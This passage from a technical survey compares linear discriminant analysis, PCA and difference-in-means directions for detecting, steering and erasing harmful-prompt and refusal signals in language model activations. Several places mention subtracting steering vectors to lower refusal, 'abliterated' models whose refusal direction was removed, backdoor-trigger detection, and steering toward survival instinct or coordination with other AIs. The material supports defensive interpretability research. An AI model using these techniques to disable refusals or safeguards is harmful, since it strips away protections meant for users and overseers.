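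The algebra also gives a better way to rank principal components than by their variance. Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture*, proved for a mixture of two normal distributions that components with larger variance need not contain more information about the groups, and derived how the distance between the groups depends on which components we keep. For equally large classes, we can get a version of this from ρ² = λ/(1 + λ). Let sⱼ² be the variance along component vⱼ, and add up

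q = Σⱼ (vⱼᵀδ)²/sⱼ²

over the components we keep (Σⱼ stands for a sum here). The best d′ within their span satisfies d′² = q/(1 − q/4). In the worked example, the top component contributes 0.17 to q and the second contributes 3.04. A designer with labels could rank all the components of an existing SVD this way at almost no cost. Chang also generated data in which the components with the largest and the smallest variance held most of the information, so keeping the first few components and dropping the first few can both fail.

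### One label gives one direction

Safety subspaces often have several dimensions, but LDA can find only one discriminant direction from a single yes/no label, because the between-class covariance of two classes, ¼δδᵀ, has rank 1. Every direction whose scores are uncorrelated with those of the first direction, W⁻¹δ, has a class gap of exactly zero. These directions all have a Fisher ratio of zero, so if software returns five "discriminant directions" for one binary label, four of them are arbitrary.

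As Fisher noted in 1938, s classes give at most s − 1 directions. A five-dimensional discriminative subspace therefore needs at least six classes, such as harmless prompts and five categories of harm. LDA requires each prompt to belong to only one class. If prompts can belong to several categories, CCA can be used instead, with a 0/1 column for each category. Jose and colleagues use CCA for this reason on images with several labels each.

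Six classes may give fewer than five useful directions, since the class means might lie close to a line or a plane. Fisher proposed a significance test that removes the best direction and checks whether the remaining differences between the class means are larger than the variation within classes can explain.

Harm categories also bring a new risk. LDA tries to separate all the classes from each other, and the categories of harm may differ more among themselves than they do from harmless text. Suppose that W is the identity matrix and that three equally large classes have these means:

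- harmless prompts at (0, 0)
- fraud at (3, 1)
- weapons at (−3, 1)

The first discriminant direction is the first axis, with λ = 6. It separates fraud from weapons and puts harmless prompts halfway between them. Both kinds of harm differ from harmless text along the second axis, which has λ = 0.22. Keeping only the first direction would give a good topic detector but lose the distinction between harmful and harmless. So a subspace can be discriminative in the technical sense and still miss harm if the labels also describe something else, such as topic.

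When two classes have the same mean but scatter differently, δ is zero, so neither LDA nor the difference in means can find a direction that separates them. Separating them requires a criterion other than the distance between means. *Geometric Dimensionality Reduction for Subsequent Classification* (Vogelstein, Bridgeford and colleagues, 2017) simulates two such classes, whose main directions of scatter are at right angles. A method that collects the top directions of each class separately, and then lets the classifier use a different covariance for each class, does well on them. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models may also contain such class differences. It passes activations through a random nonlinear map before taking a difference in means, so that some differences in scatter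 become differences in the mean.

### When dimensions outnumber prompts

LDA's advantage in the worked example depends on knowing W. For a residual stream with 4,000 dimensions, W has about eight million distinct entries, while δ has 4,000. Steering researchers often estimate both from a few hundred prompts.

With fewer prompts than dimensions, the estimate of W has no inverse. The sample has no within-class scatter in some directions, and Fisher's ratio is infinite in any of these where the class means differ. For example, if 200 prompts have linearly independent activations in 4,000 dimensions, we can solve 200 equations in 4,000 unknowns to find a direction on which every harmful prompt scores exactly 1 and every harmless prompt exactly 0. We could do the same if we had assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Wells and colleagues make the corresponding point about CCA, where the sample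 correlations all become 1. Perfect separation of the prompts used to compute a direction is therefore no evidence that it detects harm, which only new prompts can test.

Having somewhat more prompts than dimensions is not enough either. *Subspace Perspective on Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Ma and Li, 2016) bounds the expected error of the estimated directions, measured as 1 minus the squared correlation between the estimated and ideal scores. With a single label, p dimensions and n prompts, the leading term of the bound is a constant times p/(λn). For λ = 4 and 4,000 dimensions, 10,000 prompts give p/(λn) = 0.1. The theorem assumes normally distributed variables and doesn't specify the constant, so it is only a rough guide for yes/no labels, but it suggests that a few hundred prompts are far too few.

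The standard remedy is shrinkage, which adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the estimated covariance before inverting it:

w ∝ (W + γI)⁻¹δ.

When γ is close to zero this is LDA, and when γ is very large it is the difference in means, because γI then outweighs W and weights all directions equally. In the worked example W is known exactly, so shrinkage can only lower d′, which falls from 4.02 to 3.11 with γ = 10 and to 1.17 with γ = 100. When W is estimated, a moderate γ often helps, because it limits the weight of directions whose within-class variance looks small only by chance. Wells and colleagues choose the amount of shrinkage for CCA by cross-validation, testing each setting on data left out of the calculation, and find that this usually comes close to the best setting.

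Too little shrinkage may explain why Pham and colleagues found that LDA vectors steered less well overall than differences in means. They suspect that a reliable covariance estimate needs many more samples. Their jailbreaking experiments used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and set γ to 0.0001. A covariance estimate from these 256 prompts has within-class scatter in at most 254 directions. In the thousands of other directions, γ is the only variance, so inverting the covariance multiplies δ's components there by 10,000. The resulting vector probably depends mostly on those other directions, so the comparison is weak evidence about how a well-estimated LDA direction would steer.

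Vogelstein and colleagues avoid inverting a covariance matrix in high dimensions. Their method, Linear Optimal Low-rank projection (LOL), builds a d-dimensional subspace in these steps:

1. Compute the mean of each class and take the difference, δ.
2. Subtract from each example the mean of its own class.
3. Find the d − 1 directions along which the resulting data vary most.
4. Combine these directions with δ.

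Adding directions that consist mostly of noise can help, because a classifier working inside the subspace can use them to subtract that noise. In the worked example, the score along δ is proportional to h₁ + h₂, and nearly all of its noise comes from h₁. Given h₁ as well, the classifier can subtract it and recover h₂, which raises d′ from 0.80 to about 4. The classifier is again LDA, but it now needs to estimate a covariance in only d dimensions.

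Vogelstein and colleagues tested LOL on simulated data with 100 examples in 1,000 dimensions. They projected the data onto three dimensions, trained a classifier on the result and tested it on 10,000 new examples. When the class difference lay along the direction of greatest variance, all the methods were close to optimal. When the two directions were at right angles, PCA did worse, and a version that kept only the top within-class directions and left out δ did no better than chance. A sparse method, which looks for a few informative coordinates, performed well until the researchers rotated the data so that no single coordinate was informative. LOL did well in every case. The rotated version is the most relevant to language models, since single coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning.

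They also prove that, for normally distributed data and large enough samples, LOL does at least as well as PCA if, roughly, δ contains more information about the classes than the last principal component that PCA would keep. These results concern classification. LOL is limited as a filter for steering vectors because its subspace always contains δ, so projecting the difference in means onto it changes nothing. Any other steering vector would keep its components along the noisy directions that LOL included to help classification.

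### When the subspaces coincide

The simplest case in which PCA and LDA agree is a spherical within-class covariance, W = s²I, where activations scatter equally in every direction. Dividing the difference in means, δ, by the same variance in every direction doesn't change its direction, so LDA returns δ. The pooled covariance is s²I + ¼δδᵀ, and its top eigenvector is also δ. With k > 2 classes, the top k − 1 principal components also span the LDA subspace, provided the class means differ in that many directions.

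Pham and colleagues show that LDA and the difference in means agree under a weaker condition, exactly when δ is an eigenvector of W, meaning that it lies along one of the axes of the within-class scatter. Otherwise they differ by an angle whose cosine is at least 1/κ, where κ is the largest within-class variance divided by the smallest. This bound is loose. For κ = 100, as in the worked example, it allows an angle of 89 degrees, but the exact lower limit on the cosine is 2√κ/(1 + κ) = 0.198, which corresponds to 79 degrees. The class difference δ = (10, 1) reaches that limit.

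By Kantorovich's inequality, the same expression is also the smallest possible ratio of the difference in means' d′ to LDA's. In the worked example the ratio is 0.80/4.02, or 0.198, so δ = (4, 4) is the worst case for that W.

PCA also returns this direction only if δ is an eigenvector of W and the variance along it, including the class gap, is the largest. Suppose W is still diag(100, 1) but the classes differ only along the low-variance axis. The difference in means and LDA both return that axis, however small the gap. PCA returns it only if 1 + ¼‖δ‖² exceeds 100, which requires a gap of more than 19.9 within-class standard deviations. A gap of 4 standard deviations would be enough to reduce errors to 2%.

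When the class gap is large enough to dominate the variance, PCA comes close to the difference in means, whatever the shape of W. The angle between the difference in means and LDA stays the same, because making δ longer doesn't change the direction of δ or W⁻¹δ. With δ = (40, 40) in the worked example, the top principal component is at 41 degrees to the first axis, the difference in means at 45 and LDA still at 89. But with a gap this large, the choice hardly matters for classification, since all three directions misclassify fewer than one prompt in 10,000.

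A larger k makes it easier for an SVD subspace to contain the LDA direction, as long as the first k components include those with the largest (vⱼᵀδ)²/sⱼ². In a real model, those components might rank anywhere by variance. In the worked example, k = 2 is enough because two components span the whole plane.

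## Is the direction that best separates harmful prompts also the right one to add or remove?

A defence can use a direction to detect harmful prompts, by computing a score wᵀh for each activation h and comparing it with a threshold. It can also add the direction to the activations to change what the model does, or use it to erase information, by editing the activations so that they no longer reveal whether a prompt is harmful. LDA gives the best direction for detection if the classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. Adding and erasing have different solutions because they change the activations instead of only measuring them.

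### Adding

Im and Li's result about the difference in means has a short proof. Let d = h₊ − h₋ be the difference between a positive activation and its negative partner, with mean δ and covariance Σ. After we add v to the negative activation, the remaining difference is d − v, which we can write as (d − δ) + (δ − v). Its average squared length is

E‖d − v‖² = E‖d − δ‖² + 2E[(d − δ)ᵀ(δ − v)] + ‖δ − v‖².

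The middle term is zero because d − δ averages to zero. The first term is the total variance of the differences, tr(Σ), so

E‖d − v‖² = tr(Σ) + ‖δ − v‖².

Only the last term depends on v, and it vanishes when v = δ.

Weighting the directions differently doesn't change the answer, even though LDA succeeds because it does so. Squared distance treats all directions alike, but if we instead measure distance in within-class standard deviations, the last term becomes (δ − v)ᵀW⁻¹(δ − v), which is still smallest at v = δ.

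In the worked example of the previous section, with δ = (4, 4) and W = diag(100, 1), the best multiple of the LDA direction to add to harmless activations is about (0.04, 4.04). Adding it closes the gap on the second axis but leaves a gap of 3.96 on the first. The remaining gap can't be detected from the LDA score, because the shifted harmless prompts have exactly the same average score as the harmful ones. A steering vector can therefore produce the detector score typical of harmful prompts without putting the model into the state that those prompts produce.

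The LDA direction is the best to add only in the sense that it's the shortest vector that changes the LDA score by a given amount. If we measure the vector's length in within-class standard deviations instead, the best choice is again δ.

None of this proves that δ changes behaviour most. Adding a small vector v to the activations changes any measure of the model's output by approximately gᵀv, where g is the gradient of that measure with respect to the activations. Among vectors of the same length, the one along g has the largest effect. Because g depends on the later layers, it may differ from both δ and the LDA direction.

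Even the best fixed vector can reduce the average squared distance only slightly. In the worked example with random pairs, tr(Σ) is 202 and ‖δ‖² is 32, so adding δ lowers that average by 14%, from 234 to 202.

### A test on seven behaviours

Im and Li compared four kinds of steering vector at layer 13 of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The table gives the average probability (%) of the answer that shows the behaviour after they added each vector. One-boxing is a choice in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory.

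| Behaviour | Difference in means | PCA of differences | PCA of activations | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 68.9 | 46.7 | 46.9 | 41.7 |
| Corrigibility | 85.7 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 79.5 |
| One-boxing | 65.1 | 50.8 | 50.5 | 54.0 |
| Refusal | 87.5 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 79.2 |
| Self-awareness | 64.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 40.3 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7 | 54.5 | 54.8 | 43.1 |
| Wealth seeking | 63.8 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 55.8 |

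The difference-in-means vector did best on every behaviour, including when the vectors were subtracted to suppress the behaviours. Subtracting it lowered the probability of refusal to 23.3%. Subtracting the PCA vector gave 63.0%, almost the same as adding it, so the PCA vector had hardly any net effect.

However, the vectors differed in length as well as direction. The PCA vectors had length one, the classifier's vector had the length of one standard deviation along its own direction, and the difference in means was not rescaled. Im and Li tuned the multiplier for each method, but only up to 3, which may have been too low for the shorter vectors. They attributed the classifier's weaker results to its vector's length, since its direction was similar to the difference in means.

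That similarity also makes the classifier a weak stand-in for LDA. Im and Li trained the classifier by gradient descent and show that the first step from zero weights points roughly along the difference in means. Later steps can move away from that direction.

GPT-4 rated the free-text answers from 1 to 10. The classifier's vector had the largest effect on three of the seven behaviours. For corrigibility, the ratings differed by 7.6 points between adding and subtracting this vector, compared with 2.3 points for the difference in means. For refusal, the difference in means moved the rating by 0.4 points, and the classifier's vector did not change it.

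Centring could explain why PCA of the differences did so badly. Im and Li appear to have centred the differences, since they note that the first principal component would be undefined if all the differences were identical. But centring can't explain why PCA of the activations themselves also failed, because there it leaves the class gap intact. The two PCA methods scored within half a point of each other on every behaviour in the table, which suggests a common cause, such as their short vectors.

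The answer letter is another possible cause. Each pair contrasts an answer "A" with an answer "B". If the letter that shows the behaviour varies between questions, the activation difference between the two letters changes sign between pairs. It mostly cancels in the mean but adds a lot of variance, so either PCA method might return a direction for "A versus B". An uncentred SVD would have the same problem if activations differed more between the letters than between the behaviours. Running an uncentred SVD on the same pairs, with all vectors scaled to equal length, would show how much of the failure is due to centring.

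On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the intended answer, adding the difference in means lowered that answer's probability by 34 percentage points for refusal and 53 for survival instinct. Adding the classifier's vector raised it for all seven behaviours. The theorem doesn't rule out this drop, because it only covers moving negative examples to positive ones. Adding the same vector to an activation that is already positive may move it far from anything the model normally produces.

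### Erasing

To erase linear information about a yes/no label, we have to make the two class means equal. Every linear score then has the same average in both classes. For convex losses, such as the logistic loss, replacing all the scores with that average never increases the expected loss, so a linear predictor can't beat a constant guess. If the means differ, a linear predictor can beat that guess by giving a small weight to the direction of δ.

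A threshold can still separate harmful from harmless prompts when their average scores are equal. Suppose all harmless prompts score 0, while 90% of harmful prompts score −1 and the other 10% score 9. Both averages are 0, yet a threshold at −0.5 classifies 95% of prompts correctly if the classes are equally common. Nonlinear detectors can also use differences in spread, and the later layers of a transformer are nonlinear.

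In the worked example, projecting out the LDA direction removes nearly all of the second axis. The classes still differ by about 4 along the first axis, where the standard deviation is 10, so the remaining d′ is 0.40. Projecting out δ makes the class means equal, so d′ falls to zero, but it also removes much of the variation along the first axis, most of which is unrelated to harm.

We can avoid most of that damage. Let m be the overall mean and C the pooled covariance, and suppose the edit subtracts A(h − m) from each activation for some matrix A. The means become equal only if Aδ = δ. For each coordinate i, we therefore need a row aᵢ of A with aᵢᵀδ = δᵢ, and it changes that coordinate by aᵢᵀCaᵢ on average, in squared terms. Finding the smallest variance for a fixed gap between the classes is Fisher's problem again, so every row is a multiple of w = C⁻¹δ, the LDA direction. The best edit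 is

h′ = h − δ · wᵀ(h − m) / (wᵀδ).

Belrose and colleagues published this solution in 2023 as LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, along with a version for labels with more than two values. LEACE is an oblique projection because it measures along one direction, w, and subtracts along another, δ. An ordinary projection uses the same direction for both.

The table compares the three edits in the worked example. For simplicity, the overall mean is at the origin.

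| Edit | Remaining d′ | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Project out the LDA direction | 0.40 | 5.1 |
| Project out δ | 0 | 58.5 |
| LEACE | 0 | 10.0 |

If a harmful prompt has activation (12, 2) and the harmful mean is (2, 2), projecting out δ subtracts (7, 7) and leaves (5, −5). LEACE measures how much to subtract using w, which is proportional to (1, 100), so the first coordinate barely affects the amount. It subtracts only (2.1, 2.1) and leaves (9.9, −0.1).

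Even an editor who knew every label would have to move each class by half of δ, an average squared change of 8. LEACE comes close to this without using the labels of the prompts it edits, because w predicts them well. If w predicted them less well, LEACE would have to change the activations more.

Pham and colleagues found that, in two chat models, projecting out the linear discriminant analysis (LDA) direction barely changed refusals, unlike projecting out the difference in means. However, LDA depends on covariance estimates, and theirs were probably poor.

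### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguished filters from patterns in 2014, in work on brain imaging. A filter is a set of weights for extracting a signal from measurements, and a pattern describes how the signal appears in those measurements. Suppose one sensor records only noise and another records the signal plus the same noise. The best filter subtracts the first sensor from the second, so its weights are (−1, 1). But the signal appears only in the second sensor, so its pattern is (0, 1). Adding the filter as a steering vector would therefore lower the first sensor's reading, which the signal does not affect.

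LEACE needs the LDA direction as a filter to estimate how much of the signal is present, and the difference in means as the pattern to subtract.

In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) compare ways to find concept directions in image models, including the pattern. They compute it as Cov(h, y)/Var(y), where y is the label. For a yes/no label, this equals the difference in means, whatever the share of positive examples. It also gives a direction for a numerical label, such as a harm rating from 1 to 10, where there aren't two means to subtract.

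Zaigrajew and colleagues measured how well each direction detects a concept, such as an attribute of a face. They then projected the direction out of the final image representation and checked whether a classifier got worse on images without the concept, an effect they call collateral damage. A linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, separated the concepts very well. But projecting out its direction caused collateral damage, often more than projecting out directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express an activation as a few active features. They conclude that classification scores are a poor guide to such side effects. All these tests used ordinary projections, so they don't show how much an oblique one would help.

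### Steering with Fisher directions

DynaSteer, the method from *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, is evidence for steering with LDA. When a model solving a mathematics problem writes an uncertain sentence, DynaSteer deletes the sentence and has the model write it again with steering. To get labels, the researchers let the model finish its reasoning ten times from each point where it was uncertain how to continue. They labelled the point true if all ten answers were correct and false if all ten were wrong, and discarded it otherwise. DynaSteer groups the labelled examples by type of reasoning and computes an LDA direction for each group.

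The researchers also ran the method on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using other directions in place of LDA. The last two tests in the table are on programming, and the scores are percentages of problems solved.

| Test | No steering | Difference in means | SVD | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.6 | 81.5 | 81.9 | 82.9 |
| MATH500 | 69.2 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 74.8 |
| AMC23 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 47.5 |
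| HumanEval+ | 65.2 | 65.9 | 66.5 | 67.7 |
| MBPP+ | 50.3 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 54.5 |

LDA came first on all five, but by small margins. It beat the difference in means by two problems on AMC23 and 11 on MATH500.

DynaSteer adds the LDA direction to the activations and uses the LDA score to decide how strongly to steer. It's also unclear which of these uses gave LDA the advantage. Activations that already score as high as the average true example aren't steered. With the difference in means, correct reasoning received 39% as much steering as incorrect reasoning, and LDA lowered this proportion. The whole improvement could therefore come from better detection. Testing a version that sets the strength with the LDA score but adds the difference in means would show whether the choice of added direction also matters.

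DynaSteer also estimates covariances under easier conditions than Pham and colleagues did. It works on individual attention heads, which have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, and it chooses the amount of shrinkage from the data.

*Who Moved My Z Boson?* (Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking in a small transformer that generates particle collisions. The combined masses of the muon pairs it generates form a spectrum with peaks at the masses of known particles, including the Z boson. The aim was to move the Z peak without changing the rest of the spectrum, much as a defence aims to change the answers to harmful prompts but not to harmless ones.

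The researchers built vectors from the activations, using a difference in means and a linear classifier, but couldn't physically interpret how these vectors changed the spectrum. They switched to gradients, which measure how the mass of each pair responds to a small change in the activations. They compared three ways of choosing a direction from the gradients, at strengths that moved the Z peak about equally far. They measured unwanted change as the average change in the number of pairs per bin below 60 GeV, well away from the Z peak at about 91 GeV.

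| Criterion | Unwanted change |
|---|---|
| Fukunaga–Koontz | 11% |
| Difference in means | 36% |
| Fisher | 72% |

Fisher's criterion did worst because it rewards a consistent gap between the classes, even if both respond strongly. Suppose that along one direction Z pairs respond by 5 and all others by 3, with little spread. Along a second direction the responses are 2 and 0, with more spread. The gap is 2 in both cases, so Fisher's criterion prefers the first direction, which moves everything. The Fukunaga–Koontz criterion looks for a large average squared response in the target class and a small one everywhere else. It would favour the second direction unless the spread there were too large. (Contrastive covariance steering of language models rests on a related comparison.)

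The results don't show that LDA on activations would do equally badly in a language model, because they concern gradients in a network with about three million parameters and an output that researchers can measure exactly. But the objection to Fisher's criterion applies more widely, because adding the same vector to every prompt's activations moves harmful and harmless ones by the same amount, however well the vector separates them. Any selectivity has to come from the later layers or from a rule about when to steer.

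The same study shows that adding and erasing a direction can have different effects. Adding multiples of the Fukunaga–Koontz vector moved the fitted mass of the Z boson to values between 62 and 131 GeV. Erasing the direction widened the peak by about 18%, compared with 1–4% for random directions, but the peak remained and did not move much.

### Does better separation make steering work better?

Separation does help to predict which behaviours will respond to steering. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models on 38 multiple-choice datasets, seven of them about safety. They steered with the difference in means and measured how quickly the model's preference for the intended answer rose with the multiplier. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

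‖δ‖² / (tr(Σ₊) + tr(Σ₋)),

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariances of the two classes. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 within each model. After controlling for differences between datasets, it was still 0.74.

The ratio is more closely related to how accurately we can estimate δ than to how well the best detector would do. In the worked example it is only 32/202, or 0.16, although LDA misclassifies just 2% of prompts. With n independent examples per class, the expected squared error of the estimate of δ is (tr(Σ₊) + tr(Σ₋))/n, so n times the ratio is the squared length of δ divided by that error. Bhattarai and Alhanai's simulations fit this interpretation. In artificial activations with a known feature direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated steering vector matched that direction.

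Braun had found a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B on 36 datasets. Behaviours were easier to steer when the difference in means separated the activations better (higher d′), and when the individual pair differences pointed in similar directions. Separation along the LDA and logistic regression directions also predicted steering success. The LDA result is harder to interpret because Braun measured separation on the training activations, with only 500 samples in 4,096 dimensions.

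These correlations are across behaviours, so they can help a designer judge whether refusal is likely to respond to steering. They don't show that, for a given behaviour, the direction with the highest d′ is the best one to add. Braun also computed vectors for the same behaviours using seven prompt styles, some with instructions or worked examples. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered the model about equally well.

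## Where does the harmful signal lie in real models?

In the two-dimensional examples, we chose where the difference between harmful and harmless prompts lay. In a real model, researchers have to measure where it lies before they can tell whether an SVD will keep it.

### Harm and the direction of greatest variance

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) measured the harmful signal in 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. Each family has a base model without assistant training, an instruction-tuned model, and an "abliterated" model, whose weights can no longer write to the refusal direction.

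The harm directions came from 100 prompts in AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Another 50 of each were used to choose the layer. The evaluation used new prompts from both collections and three datasets not used in the fitting: harmful requests from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and harmless XSTest questions that sound dangerous.

Every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop, and almost no Alpaca prompt does. A classifier that looks only at the final punctuation can therefore separate the two collections almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer removed this punctuation before recording any activations.

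The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But a deployed detector has to use one threshold, and because most prompts are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. The last column of the table therefore gives the share of harmful prompts detected when 1% of harmless prompts are wrongly flagged. All figures are averages over the 12 models.

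| Direction | AUROC | Detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for AUROC | 0.982 | 80% |
| Difference in means | 0.975 | 71% |
| Top principal component of harmless prompts | 0.665 | 1% |
| Random | 0.641 | 3% |

The top two rows differ by only 0.007 in AUROC but by nine percentage points in detection. To see why, suppose that the scores in each class follow normal distributions with the same variance. Then

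AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), and the share detected at 1% false alarms is Φ(d′ − 2.33).

An AUROC of 0.975 corresponds to d′ = 2.77 and one of 0.982 to d′ = 2.97, which gives detection rates of 67% and 74% at a 1% false-alarm rate. AUROC hardly changes because both directions already rank nearly all pairs correctly. But many harmful prompts score near the threshold, so a small shift in scores moves many of them past it. ShieldGemma, a larger safety classifier with nine billion parameters, also had a high AUROC on these prompts (0.939) but detected only 30% of the harmful ones at the same false-alarm rate.

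The principal component was hardly better than a random direction, which beat it in four of the 12 models. Its AUROC of 0.665 is inflated because Llorente-Saguer reversed the sign of any unsupervised score whose AUROC was below 0.5 on the evaluation data. At a 1% false alarm rate, the component detected about 1% of harmful prompts, the same as guessing.

The main component along which harmless prompts vary was, on average, at 82 degrees to the difference in means. Projecting the difference in means onto this component would therefore keep only about 2% of the squared length, and no more than 6% in any of the models. So the component has little to do with harm.

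An SVD safety subspace could still capture harm, because Llorente-Saguer tested only one component of a matrix that contained only harmless prompts. SVD defences typically keep several components, often from a matrix of differences between harmful and harmless activations, which includes the class difference.

The study also does not show how well LDA would perform. It labels the difference in means "LDA", which is correct only if the within-class covariance is spherical. The optimised direction was on average 9 degrees from the difference in means, but the optimisation started from the difference in means, so a true LDA direction could be much further away.

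Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did adjust for the covariance, though for truthfulness and sentiment rather than harm. They used the shrinkage formula (W + γI)⁻¹δ in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, varying γ to move from an LDA-like direction to the difference in means. They compared directions at steering strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for detection was. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference in means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matching texts for detection and steering.

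### Which prompts go into the matrix

PCA does much better when the matrix contains both harmful and harmless prompts. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) found that the two classes separated in a plot of the top two components. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) reported a fairly clear separation in most of its chat models, though not in a Gemma model.

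If a share π of the prompts is harmful, the pooled covariance is W + π(1 − π)δδᵀ, where W is the within-class covariance and δ is the difference between the class means. The factor π(1 − π) is ¼ for a balanced set but only about 0.01 if 1% of prompts are harmful. The class difference then contributes about 1/25 as much variance and may drop out of the top components.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) observed this effect with prompts that contained a trigger, a phrase that activates hidden behaviour planted in the model during training. PCA separated these prompts from the rest when the data included 313 of them, but not when it included only ten. Assembling equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts therefore requires the labels, even if the SVD doesn't use them.

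An earlier paper, *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), reported AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.96 in six small Qwen models, also using the top principal component of harmless prompts. These scores don't necessarily contradict the poor result for harmless prompts alone, because the method flagged any prompt whose activation formed an unusually large or small angle with that component. A harmful prompt can have an unusual angle even if harm lies along some other direction.

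Punctuation may also have helped. The earlier paper compared AdvBench with Alpaca and read activations at the last token. Its description of the data doesn't mention removing full stops. The angles of the harmful prompts varied only about a tenth as much as those of the harmless ones. We would expect the harmful prompts to cluster like this if they all ended in the same token.

### Does the model use its high-variance directions?

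*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) tested how well a model works when it keeps only its high-variance directions. In GPT-2, two of the 768 dimensions contained 90% of the variance after an early layer, but projecting the activations onto them ruined the model's predictions. In a Mistral model, the top 128 PCA directions overlapped by only 4% with the 128 CCA directions that best related a middle layer to the last one. Two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional stream would overlap by about 3%, if overlap is measured as the share of squared length kept when one is projected onto the other.

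The low overlap is partly due to the method. CCA directions are filters, and whitening reduces their weight along high-variance directions even when those directions carry some of the signal. The GPT-2 result doesn't have this problem, but it is about text prediction in general rather than harm.

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) found a similar mismatch when predicting whether a model's answers were correct. In early layers, a few directions contained most of the variance, but the signal that predicted correctness was spread over many others. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that PCA did worse than most other methods at both detecting concepts and steering in recent benchmarks.

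### The harm direction depends on how we read it

A prompt has one activation per token at each layer, which researchers must reduce to a single vector. In the main comparison above, Llorente-Saguer used max pooling, which takes the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens. The usual alternative is to use only the last token's activation, as Arditi and colleagues did to find their refusal direction. In a chat model, this token is part of the template that marks the end of the user's message.

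In the four instruction-tuned models, the harm directions from these two readings were about 73 degrees apart at the same layer. Each direction had an average AUROC of 0.99 on activations read the same way as those it came from, and at least 0.94 on activations read the other way. Directions that detect harm very well can therefore still be far apart.

Llorente-Saguer then projected the last-token direction out of the activations and fitted new detectors. The average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.71 with last-token readings but barely changed with max pooling, where the difference in means kept at least 89% of its length.

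Another drawback of max pooling for steering is that the pooled vector is generally not an activation the model ever had, because the largest values of different coordinates can come from different tokens. A last-token difference, by contrast, is a difference between averages of activations that do occur in the model. The max-pooled vector also depends on the arbitrary choice of coordinates. Longer prompts tend to have larger maxima, so differences in prompt length could also affect the harm direction.

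Last-token readings also detected more harmful prompts in most comparisons. With the chat template, they detected 91% at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 81% for max pooling on raw prompts in the same four models. But without the template, they detected only 69%. Sadeghi and Becker likewise found that the last token worked better than max pooling for truthfulness and sentiment in all three of their models.

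Small changes in token position may matter less. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted detectors for a model's preferences at several tokens between the user's message and the reply. The detectors pointed in essentially the same direction in the middle and later layers.

The harmful signal also varies by layer. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) followed harmful prompts through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their projections onto each layer's harm direction were near zero in roughly the first eight layers, then rose steadily. Llorente-Saguer found that linear detection in Qwen2.5 was good in the late layers but had an AUROC below 0.80 in layers 2 to 20.

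Instruction tuning can also rotate the harm direction. In Gemma 3 it did so by 73 degrees, and the base model's direction then detected only 18% of harmful prompts in the instruction-tuned model, compared with 75% for the tuned model's own direction. In the other three families the rotation was 17 to 39 degrees, and detection fell much less.

These directions may not measure harm itself. *False Sense of Security* (2025) compared malicious prompts with harmless versions that had the same structure, and the two clustered together in plots of the activations. Llorente-Saguer's good results on new datasets, including XSTest, make it unlikely that the detectors rely only on alarming words, but those datasets don't pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same structure.

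Detecting harm also differs from causing refusal. Abliteration removes the direction that makes a model refuse, but the abliterated models still distinguished harmful prompts internally. The AUROC of the optimised direction stayed within 0.007 of its value in the instruction-tuned versions.

### How many dimensions does harm occupy?

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, looked for a subspace covering 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams, racial hate and weapons. They trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, for each kind on the attention outputs of Llama 3.1 8B. Each probe used ten harmful prompts, and all the probes shared the same ten harmless prompts from Alpaca. They then stacked the 55 weight vectors in a matrix and applied SVD. In all but one layer, a single component kept at least 95% of the total squared length.

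A set of probe vectors can have low rank even if the activations vary in many dimensions. *PluriHarms* (2026) applied PCA to a model's activations on prompts with human harm ratings. The first 42 components accounted for only 64% of the variance, and it took 119 to reach 95%. Those components also reflect topic, style and everything else that varies between prompts, so 119 isn't the number of harm dimensions.

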